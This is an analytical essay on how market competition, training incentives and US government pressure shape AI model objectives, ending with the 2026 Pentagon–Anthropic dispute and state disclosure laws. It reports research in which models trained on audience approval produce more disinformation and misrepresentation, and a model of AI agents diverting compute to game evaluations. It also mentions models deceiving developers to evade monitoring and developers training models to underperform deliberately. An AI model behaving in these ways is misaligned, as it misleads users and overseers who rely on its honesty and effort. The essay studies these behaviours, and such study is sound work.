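Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A is better for 60% of patients and drug B for the other 40%, but the doctor cannot tell which patients are which. The doctor scores 10 points for prescribing the better drug and 0 for the worse one. Developer A, whose sponsor makes drug A, shares the doctor's goal but gains 6 extra points whenever the doctor prescribes A and loses 6 whenever the doctor prescribes B. Developer B has the opposite bias. The average of their goals is then exactly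 the doctor's goal:

((goal + bias) + (goal − bias)) / 2 = goal

Each developer releases a model and cannot change it afterwards. The doctor tests both models and uses the one that gives better results. These are the average scores per patient:

| Model the doctor uses | Doctor | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends drug A | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Always recommends the better drug | 10 | 11.2 | 8.8 |

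Without a rival, developer A would release the first model. The doctor would follow its advice, since drug A is more likely to be the right one without further information, and 40% of patients would get the wrong drug. Developer B would then score 0, but it would score 8.8 if it won the doctor over with an honest model. It might first try a model that is only slightly more accurate than A's and errs in favour of drug B. Developer A could then win the doctor back with a more accurate model of its own. This competition can end only when the doctor has a model that makes no mistakes.

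The general proof works in the same way. Suppose the developers settle on models that serve the user badly. Any one of them could win the user over by releasing the model that a perfectly aligned developer would release. If none does, each must prefer things as they are, and so must the weighted average of their goals. But that average is the user's own goal, and the user would do better with the aligned model, which is a contradiction. If the average only approximates the user's goal, the theorem guarantees the user at least:

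value of a perfectly aligned model − 2ε

This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning any set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own model. Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a user who consults all the models at once, if a single aligned model could have taught the user the best action.

If developer B leaves the market, the only average left is developer A's own goal, which differs from the doctor's by 6 points. The guarantee falls from 10 to 10 − 2 × 6 = −2, which provides no protection, and developer A can again recommend its sponsor's drug to everyone.

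The doctor is protected because the two biases oppose each other, not because of the number of developers. If the maker of drug A sponsored fifty developers, all fifty would be content with a model that always recommended drug A. Opposing biases don't need to be equally strong. If developer B's bias were 4 points instead of 6, the biases would still cancel out with weights of 40% for A and 60% for B, since 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 × 4.

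A merger would have a different effect from an exit, even though the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 10,000 after either. A company that owned both models and profited equally from both drugs would have no reason to favour either drug, although it could charge the doctor more.

### How often the condition holds

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of AI models' judgements comes closer to a person's judgements than the best single model. In the first test, they asked OpenAI's GPT‑4.1 mini to rate 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated its ratings as the user's. They reworded the instructions to create 100 slightly different AI raters. The best weighted average of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single rater.

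In the second test, the target was real people's average ratings of films, and the best weighted average reduced the error by about 71%. The weights mattered, since a simple average did worse than the best single rater. The third test used people's and nine language models' answers to American opinion surveys. The best combination of models again matched individual respondents more closely than any one model did.

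These results show that averaging can remove errors that differ from rater to rater. But the 100 raters in the first two tests were one model with reworded instructions, so their errors resembled random mistakes. Commercial developers may share a bias because they earn money in the same way. The tests also measured average error, while the theorem depends on the largest error, and none involved competition.

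Random errors can also require a large number of developers. Collina and colleagues calculate how many are enough if every developer aims at the user's goal and misses it at random:

k > ln(2 × actions × situations / δ) / (2ε²)

Here δ is the acceptable chance that the condition fails. With 10 actions, 10 situations, an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 415 developers, far more than the 47 the OECD counted. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case and gives every developer the same weight.

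Collina and colleagues also simulated small markets with up to six developers and calculated the worst equilibrium for the user. In most of these markets, the user did significantly better with two developers than with one. This supports the idea that a monopoly is especially risky, although the developers were represented as columns in a payoff table and had no training costs to recover.

### What the theorem assumes

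The user must know how well each model will serve them and draw the right conclusions from its advice. A doctor could judge the models by comparing patients' recoveries, but someone who asks whether to leave a job can't easily find out what would have happened with different advice.

The theorem also requires developers to commit to their models. Collina and colleagues justify this by pointing out that training is expensive and the weights stay fixed once a company deploys a model. But xAI and OpenAI have both changed a model's behaviour overnight by editing its system prompt. A developer could attract users with an honest model and make it less honest once those users found it hard to leave.

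The theorem assumes that every developer has the same information. If developer B's model were much less capable than A's, B could not win the doctor over by being honest. A rival with opposing interests therefore protects users only if it can build a model good enough for them to switch to.

Finally, developers have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a court in which two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants convictions, the defence lawyer wants acquittals, and their goals add up to the judge's. If each assumes that the judge hears nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict without further evidence. The defence lawyer correctly identifies all the innocent defendants but also describes half the guilty ones as innocent, which is just credible enough for the judge to acquit. The judge then reaches the right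 verdict in two-thirds of cases, the same share as if she convicted everyone. Consulting several biased models is therefore not enough if their developers ignore each other.

### Users who want different things

The theorem concerns a single user with a single goal, but a developer's model serves millions of people who disagree. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to many users and shows that the result depends on whether developers can treat them differently.

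If developers can personalise their models, each can commit to a separate way of answering each user. The condition then applies to each user separately. The developers' interests in what that user does must average out to the user's own goal, and those interests must not depend on what anyone else does. If this holds, every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model that has only the information all the developers share.

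Without personalisation, this guarantee can fail completely. Suppose developer 1 owns a stake in one shop and developer 2 owns a stake in a competing shop. Each shop chooses a product to stock, or stocks nothing if it has no idea what will sell. A developer gains 1 point if its own shop picks the right product and 2 points if the other shop stocks nothing.

If both developers release uninformative models, both shops stock nothing and each developer gets 2 points. A developer that released an informative model would help both shops at once and get only 1 point, so neither does. With personalisation, each developer can inform only its own shop, and has a reason to do so whatever the other does. Competition then leads both shops to choose well and leaves each developer with 1 point instead of 2.

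New users can cause the same problem without personalisation, because a developer may withhold information from everyone to keep it from the newcomer. In the personalised version, existing users keep their guarantee when someone new arrives.

Collina and colleagues treat open-weight models as impersonal, because everyone downloads the same weights. This leaves out the possibility that users retrain the model themselves. For impersonal models, they prove a guarantee under a stronger condition, in which each developer's goal is close to a weighted sum of its users' goals. When a developer's model can reveal everything it has learned, the most a user can lose is:

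2ε / λ

Here λ is the largest weight any developer gives to that user. With an error of 0.05 and a weight of one-seventh, the guarantee would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it offers little protection to users to whom every developer gives little weight.

To illustrate these weights, the researchers compared language models' survey answers with those of American political groups. The weight on a model's worst-served group ranged from about one-seventh for the best model to less than one ten-thousandth for the worst. A choice of two or three models greatly improved these figures, because different models fitted different groups. Very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest group to match.

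Personalisation has drawbacks that the theorem leaves out. In the theorem, every developer can offer each user a tailored model before the user chooses, but a real assistant adapts through months of conversation. This makes the assistant harder to leave, which weakens the competition that the guarantee depends on. Tailoring can also mean repeating what each user already believes, as Grok 3 did on abortion.

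### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found that models became less truthful when trained to win over an audience. They used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters each. Each wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

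For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT‑4o mini played all 20, using a different life story for each. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages the majority preferred. In a second method, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments.

The trained models usually beat the originals in new contests. The largest gain was for Qwen's social media posts, at 7.5 percentage points above an even split. GPT‑4o then checked the messages for problems. The table gives the percentage it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

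| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 → 1.27 (+40%) | 2.28 → 2.60 (+14%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 → 7.23 (+27%) | 5.08 → 6.41 (+26%) |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 → 29.87 (+12%) | 23.02 → 24.97 (+8%) |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 → 4.79 (+189%) | 7.78 → 5.53 (−29%) |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60 → 1.86 (+16%) | 0.98 → 1.37 (+40%) |

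Nine of the ten rates rose, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. Some of the large percentage increases were small in absolute terms. The 189% increase amounts to about three extra posts in every hundred, and Llama's rate for the same problem fell by about two in every hundred. Some of the false claims were also minor. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material, and one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the news story said at least 78. Populism is also a debatable sign of misalignment, since a candidate may sincerely hold populist views.

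The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, which they described only by traits such as age, education and income. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by 19% and 18% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%. The effect therefore depends on the audience as well as the training.

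In a further test, real people compared sales pitches from the original Llama with pitches from the version trained with text feedback. They preferred the trained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. The test did not measure whether they noticed false claims.

Every contest had two competing messages, so the experiment cannot show whether more competitors would make models less truthful. Both messages also came from the same model during training. The experiment tests training on an audience's approval, which a monopolist could also do by showing people two drafts and training on the one they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT‑4o on users' clicks in much the same way.

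The audience was also not the model's user. A seller who uses a model to persuade shoppers may accept an invented claim if it doesn't lead to returns. The developer can limit such uses. When El and Zou tried to train GPT‑4o mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election data, although they found no similar restriction on sales or social media content. Nobody could enforce such a limit on the open-weight models they had downloaded.

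### Who pays for a model's mistakes

Competition among the businesses that use a model also affects how much anyone spends on making it safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one developer sells model access to several competing firms. For example, travel agencies might use the model to answer customers, and an agency loses money when the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for more safety training.

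As in Spence's example, the developer may invest too little because it pays for all of the training but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose training that costs the developer $1 million would save each of five agencies $400,000, or $2 million in total. If the developer can recover 40% of the savings through higher fees, it would earn $800,000, which is less than the training costs, so it does not do the training. The agencies would all gain if they paid for it jointly, but each negotiates separately.

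The agencies have a different incentive, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. They therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

More competition can still reduce the total. Suppose there are *m* agencies, and γ measures how similar their services are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If doubling the amount of safety training halves the cost of accidents, and the agencies do at least some training themselves, then the amount of training behind each agency's model is proportional to:

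√(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 + γ(m − 1))

With γ at 0.5, going from two agencies to five lowers this amount by about 17%, because each agency sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents. With very many agencies, the developer's own training helps so many customers that it can replace the agencies' training, and the amount rises again.

Tsoy finds that the developer invests more if it charges a subscription than a fee per token, because a fee per token discourages agencies from using the model. A legal minimum for safety also raises investment, but a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

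The main model has only one developer, so it does not show what competition between developers would do. It also leaves out catastrophic risks. In the model, an accident affects investment only if it costs an agency money, so nobody would have a reason to fix a chatbot that misled customers without their noticing.

### When AI agents pursue their own scores

A model's objectives can also conflict with those of the firm that uses it, even if no developer intended this. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies whether market prices could limit the damage. In the paper's setup, each firm has an AI agent that divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. The agent's reward depends on the firm's profit and the agent's score on the unauthorised task.

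If agents in general neglect useful work, firms need fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so each agent has a stronger incentive to do it. Pinter calls this effect price discipline. It works only because the agent's reward gives some weight to profit.

Price discipline weakens if neglecting useful work also raises the risk of a loss to every firm. Such a loss would reduce profits but not the agents' scores. Suppose one more unit of computing capacity would earn $100 in useful work, while the unauthorised task would give the agent a reward equivalent to $90.

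- If few agents divert capacity, there might be a 5% chance of a disaster that destroys half of all profits. Useful work is then worth $97.50 on average, and the agent does it.
- If many agents divert capacity, the chance might be 40%. Even if scarcity raised the return on useful work to $105, it would be worth only $84 on average, and the agent would divert capacity too.

Each situation sustains itself, so the same economy could end up in either. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values of the quantities involved, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with little diversion. This is weak evidence, because nobody has measured those quantities.

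Pinter also considers a single controller that directs the agents of many firms. Such a controller would take into account that diverting capacity lowers the wages its firms pay, which makes diversion more attractive. It would also take into account that a disaster would hit all of its firms, which makes diversion less attractive. Diversion could therefore rise or fall. Many firms already rely mainly on one developer's model, but copies of a model are not a common controller unless something coordinates them.

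### What users can judge

The theorem and the experiment point in opposite directions mainly because their users have different information. Collina and colleagues assume that users can tell how well each model serves them. El and Zou's audience saw only the messages and could not check the facts. Suppose a candid model is worth 8 points to its users but seems worth 6, while a flattering one is worth 5 but seems worth 8. Competing developers will offer the candid model if users measure results and the flattering one if users go by impressions. More rivals would increase the pressure in both cases. El and Zou suggest that the problem might be smaller outside their simulations, because real users can look things up and punish fabrication.

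Competition should therefore work better for programming tools than for personal advice. A company can run the same job on two models and see which program works, while someone with a personal problem will probably act on one answer and never learn how the other would have turned out.

If only some users check results, the size of the market also matters. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model costs $5 billion to train and $1 per unit to run, and that 20% of customers are careful, meaning they check results. In a market of 10 billion units, a developer that served only the careful customers would need to charge $3.50 per unit to cover its costs, while one that served everyone else could charge about $1.63. In a market ten times as large, the two prices would be $1.25 and about $1.06. So high training costs can leave careful users without a model that suits them, even though they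 would recognise one.

Careful users still need a developer whose interests differ from the others'. If every free assistant were funded by advertising, all their developers would gain from answers that leave room for an ad, and no weighted average of the developers' goals would remove that bias. One equally good assistant without ads would restore the guarantee, if it could cover its costs. Developers may also share biases because they train their models in similar ways.

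A direct test would vary both the number of developers and what users know. Researchers could repeat El and Zou's experiment with one, two and five separately trained models, and tell half of the audiences afterwards which claims were false. If having more developers improved truthfulness only for the models whose audiences were told, that would support the theorem and explain the original result.

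Even well-informed users would not solve the problems that Tsoy and Pinter describe, because part of the harm falls on people who did not choose the model. A firm that installs an unreliable agent bears only a small part of a disaster that hits every firm, and a rival developer cannot win that firm's business by offering to protect the others. Similarly, a seller whose model deceives shoppers bears little of the harm, and a rival developer cannot win the seller's business by offering to protect the shoppers. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act already prohibits deceptive sales practices, so regulation may deter the seller more than competition does.

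## The US government and a handful of developers

Governments are largely responsible for protecting people from the effects of models they did not choose. This should be easier when there are few developers. If a team of inspectors needs three months to examine one developer, it can examine four in a year, but covering all 47 developers the OECD counted in that time would take 12 teams. However, officials who want models to serve the government's own ends also have fewer companies to pressure. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the clearest case of this so far.

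### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

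In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of what followed. National security agencies used Claude Gov, a separate set of models with a looser usage policy than the public models. That looser policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

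In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered similar wording for all the department's AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two of them.

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also objected that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If an agency lawfully bought the phone location records of 10 million people, its analysts could study only a few of those people, but a model could work out where each one sleeps, worships and protests. A contract for all lawful uses might permit that analysis, but Anthropic's policy would probably forbid it.

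The two restrictions were terms in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. The Pentagon was therefore asking Anthropic to drop a usage policy, which requires no retraining. But training also affects what a model will do, whatever the contract allows. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this.

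### The blacklisting and OpenAI's agreement

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. In a statement, Amodei called these threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic also said that the Pentagon's latest contract language had "made virtually no progress" on the two uses.

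About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Both allowed the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude.

Losing the $200 million contract would have done Anthropic little harm, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged almost that much a day. The ban on dealing with military contractors was far more dangerous. Google sells Anthropic computing power and also supplies Gemini to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's order, taken literally, would have made Google choose between them. When a few companies supply most cloud computing, a government with influence over them can cripple a developer without acting against its models.

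OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes wording that lets the military use the company's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law and established safety protocols. It also lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

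OpenAI had thus accepted the wording that Anthropic refused, while objecting to the same two uses. It relied more on technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, and it operates and can update classifiers (programs that check how a model is being used). In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI's approach has one advantage over Anthropic's, in that a developer that can see a violation may be able to stop it. But the contract gives OpenAI less ground for objecting to a lawful form of surveillance that its classifiers block.

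OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. Some OpenAI and Google employees later filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic.

### Two laws and two courts

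Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It sued in California over one designation, as well as Trump's order and the ban on contractors. The other designation rested on a 2018 supply chain law that requires challenges to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

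On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She made her block permanent. The Pentagon's main justification was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, complained among other things of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". According to MeriTalk, the ruling also covered orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier lawfully.

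The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's support for AI regulation.

The disagreement comes partly from the laws' wording. The law before Lin concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. The 2018 law also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" one. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read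 the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the start of December 2026, the position was therefore as follows:

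| Measure | Latest ruling | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under the older defence law | Unlawful (27 August) | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Unlawful (27 August) | Blocked |
| Designation under the 2018 supply chain law | Lawful (25 September) | In force; Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The surviving designation bars the military, and contractors in their work for it, from using Claude. Anthropic might not win the business back even if it defeats the designation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic by 10 September, and that officials expected to move the rest by October.

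### The government's case

The government argued that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. That argument has force even for people who share Anthropic's worries, because voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses the military. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility, but a ship's crew with 60 seconds to stop a swarm of drones would have no time to call, so for a commander it would have worked like a veto.

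The government also had reason to care whether it could trust the people who train a model. Its lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. A developer that disapproved of a task could train a model to do it badly, and tests might not reveal this. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

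Lin answered much of this with facts. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. That helped Anthropic's case, but it also means that any buyer of a frontier model has to rely partly on the developer's good faith.

Distrust is a good reason for the government to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why a company that makes boots for the army should stop using Claude to write its invoices, as Hegseth's ban on contractors implied. The government's conduct also undermined its claim that Anthropic was a threat. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, US agencies began working with Anthropic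 on its new Mythos model, which the company had offered for defensive cybersecurity.

The agreement with OpenAI is also hard to reconcile with Michael's warning, in his memo, that Anthropic might disable or change its model during an operation. Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov that would allow this, whereas OpenAI runs its own safety system and can update it while the military is using the model. If the main danger were a supplier's continuing control, the Pentagon should have been more worried about OpenAI's arrangement.

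The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to other developers. Henderson objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. On that reading, OpenAI's red lines could make it a supply chain risk if a future defence secretary considered them unreasonable. Developers could keep their restrictions only as long as the government found them acceptable, at least for military work.

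### What a willing rival did to Anthropic's bargaining power

At the meeting in February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. An example shows why those vendors mattered. Suppose unrestricted use of Claude is worth $300 million a year to the Pentagon, and it thinks the two restrictions would reduce that value by $40 million, to $260 million.

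- If no other developer has a usable model, the Pentagon is better off accepting the restrictions than going without.
- If a rival offers an unrestricted model worth $270 million, the Pentagon should switch.
- If the rival's model is worth only $240 million, the Pentagon should stay with Claude and accept the restrictions.

So a developer can insist on restrictions only if accepting them would hurt the customer less than switching to a rival. Anthropic had a lead over its rivals, since the Pentagon kept negotiating after the blacklisting and needed more than six months to move its classified work. But the lead was evidently not large enough to make the Pentagon accept the restrictions, and Hegseth may also have wanted to make an example of the company, as Lin concluded.

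OpenAI's agreement came after the blacklisting, so the agreement cannot have caused the blacklisting. The prospect that OpenAI, Google or xAI would agree weakened Anthropic, and OpenAI's agreement then made it easier for the Pentagon to carry out its threat. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon replaced Claude with systems that included OpenAI's models and Gemini.

More developers would have made a united refusal less likely. If each developer independently had a 70% chance of refusing the Pentagon's terms, the chance that all of them refused would be 34% with three developers but only about 3% with ten. By this reasoning, a concentrated market protects developers' restrictions from the government, because the government has fewer alternatives. But this protection is fragile, because developers' decisions are not independent: each can see what happened to the last one that refused. A government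 with no alternative supplier also has more reason to use compulsion, so a single developer would have faced the Defense Production Act instead of competition from a rival.

The same reasoning applies to bad restrictions. If a monopolist refused to let the government use its model to inspect the monopolist's safety practices, the public would benefit if the government had other suppliers.

### The withdrawal of two models

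On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all users. The models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT‑5.6 at the government's request.

That same month, an executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that these measures together amount to licensing in practice. Developers have good reason to join a voluntary scheme if the government can remove their products from the market. If a model earns $50 million a day, a 19-day withdrawal costs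 its developer $950 million in sales, and some customers may never come back.

Neither the framework nor the withdrawal necessarily changes a model's objectives. Examiners could spend the 30 days looking only for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which is a sensible use of early access. But they could also ask for changes to what a model says about the government, and a developer waiting to release a model would find it hard to refuse. There is no evidence that examiners have done this, but outsiders could not easily find out if they had, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

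Early access of this kind also depends on there being few developers. Officials can arrange it by telephone with three or four companies, but not with dozens. With that many, they would probably have to write general rules, which the companies could read and challenge in court. Concentration therefore makes it easier for the government to regulate by private request.

### What the disclosure laws reach

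Three states have chosen published rules. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The federal government has instead obtained voluntary commitments through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) and the text of SB 53.

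| Measure | Whom it covers | What it requires | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; some duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | Catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Critical safety risks |
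| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Critical safety risks |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Internal safety team and outside auditor by 31 December 2026 (voluntary) | Internal controls, with minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 |

Such laws cover little of a model's behaviour. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The flattering version of GPT‑4o, Grok's searches for Musk's opinions and a chatbot that gives vague shopping advice to sell advertisements would fall outside this definition.

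The law touches on objectives in extreme cases. A developer must report when a model deceives it to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers must also publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. This reveals part of the usage policy, but not which reward signals the developer used or how it weighted them.

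A narrow law has advantages, because if a state could penalise developers for their models' answers about abortion or immigration, its officials would gain the kind of control over values that people fear from companies. Legislators can avoid this by requiring disclosure without prescribing content. For example, they could require developers to publish their specifications and system prompts and report what they reward in training. None of the three state laws requires this much disclosure.

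The penalties are small for the largest companies. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine would matter mainly because of the publicity. Revenue thresholds also exempt many of the developers whose open-weight models now handle most of OpenRouter's traffic, and a US state would have difficulty inspecting a company in China.

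The accord has no legal penalty and its standards are unfinished, so it is too early to say whether auditors will look at objectives. An audit of "internal controls" could be useful if it covered who can edit a system prompt and who approved the last change. When Grok began talking about South Africa, xAI said an employee had bypassed its review, which is the kind of failure such an audit could find.

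### METR and the evidence Anthropic withheld

METR has already shown that an outside reviewer with good access can discover things that readers of a company's report cannot. Anthropic let it examine internal data for the November 2026 assessment that found a marked acceleration in the company's progress. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said publicly that the report had understated this acceleration.

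Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Outside scrutiny at least gave the company a reason to explain itself, though the timing doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

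Anthropic still decided what the public could see, and it redacted much of METR's evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could not have done the work without access from Anthropic, and a developer with something to hide could refuse it. The public would then learn more about the companies that cooperate than about those that most need examining.

Competition thus gave Anthropic a reason for secrecy, as it had given OpenAI a reason not to show its models' full reasoning. A regulator with the legal right to demand documents could work around this secrecy by reading the full evidence in confidence and publishing its conclusions.

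METR's assessment measured the pace of research and did not examine what Claude is trained to value. An audit of a model's objectives would need training records, which developers are likely to guard at least as closely as data on the pace of research, because those records reveal how to build a competitive model.

Auditors have reason to be cautious in a concentrated market because each client provides a large share of their income. Suppose three firms audit six equally valuable developers, two each. A firm that loses a client after a critical report loses half its income from this work. If the three firms shared 47 such clients, it would lose only about 6%. Illinois will require independent audits, but auditors can stay independent more easily if a regulator assigns them or if developers must explain any dismissal.

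### Easier to inspect and easier to press

A small number of developers can also organise more easily to influence the government. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups lobby more effectively because each member receives a larger share of the benefit. If a proposed audit law would cost the industry $1 billion, a developer with 40% of the market would save $400 million by defeating it, while one with 2% would save only $20 million and might leave the lobbying to others.

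Large developers do not always want the same thing, though. Anthropic has campaigned for AI regulation, and Amodei told staff that this was one reason the Pentagon disfavoured the company. A leading developer may also support rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Thresholds such as New York's $500 million reduce that danger by exempting small companies, but they also leave those companies' models unexamined.

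The US government has unusual influence because most of the leading closed models come from American companies. It buys their products, controls exports of their technology and regulates the suppliers of their computing power. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, used a lawsuit to obtain records of the military's close ties with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. People in other countries use the same models but cannot vote for the officials who pressure those companies, and their own governments have much less bargaining power.

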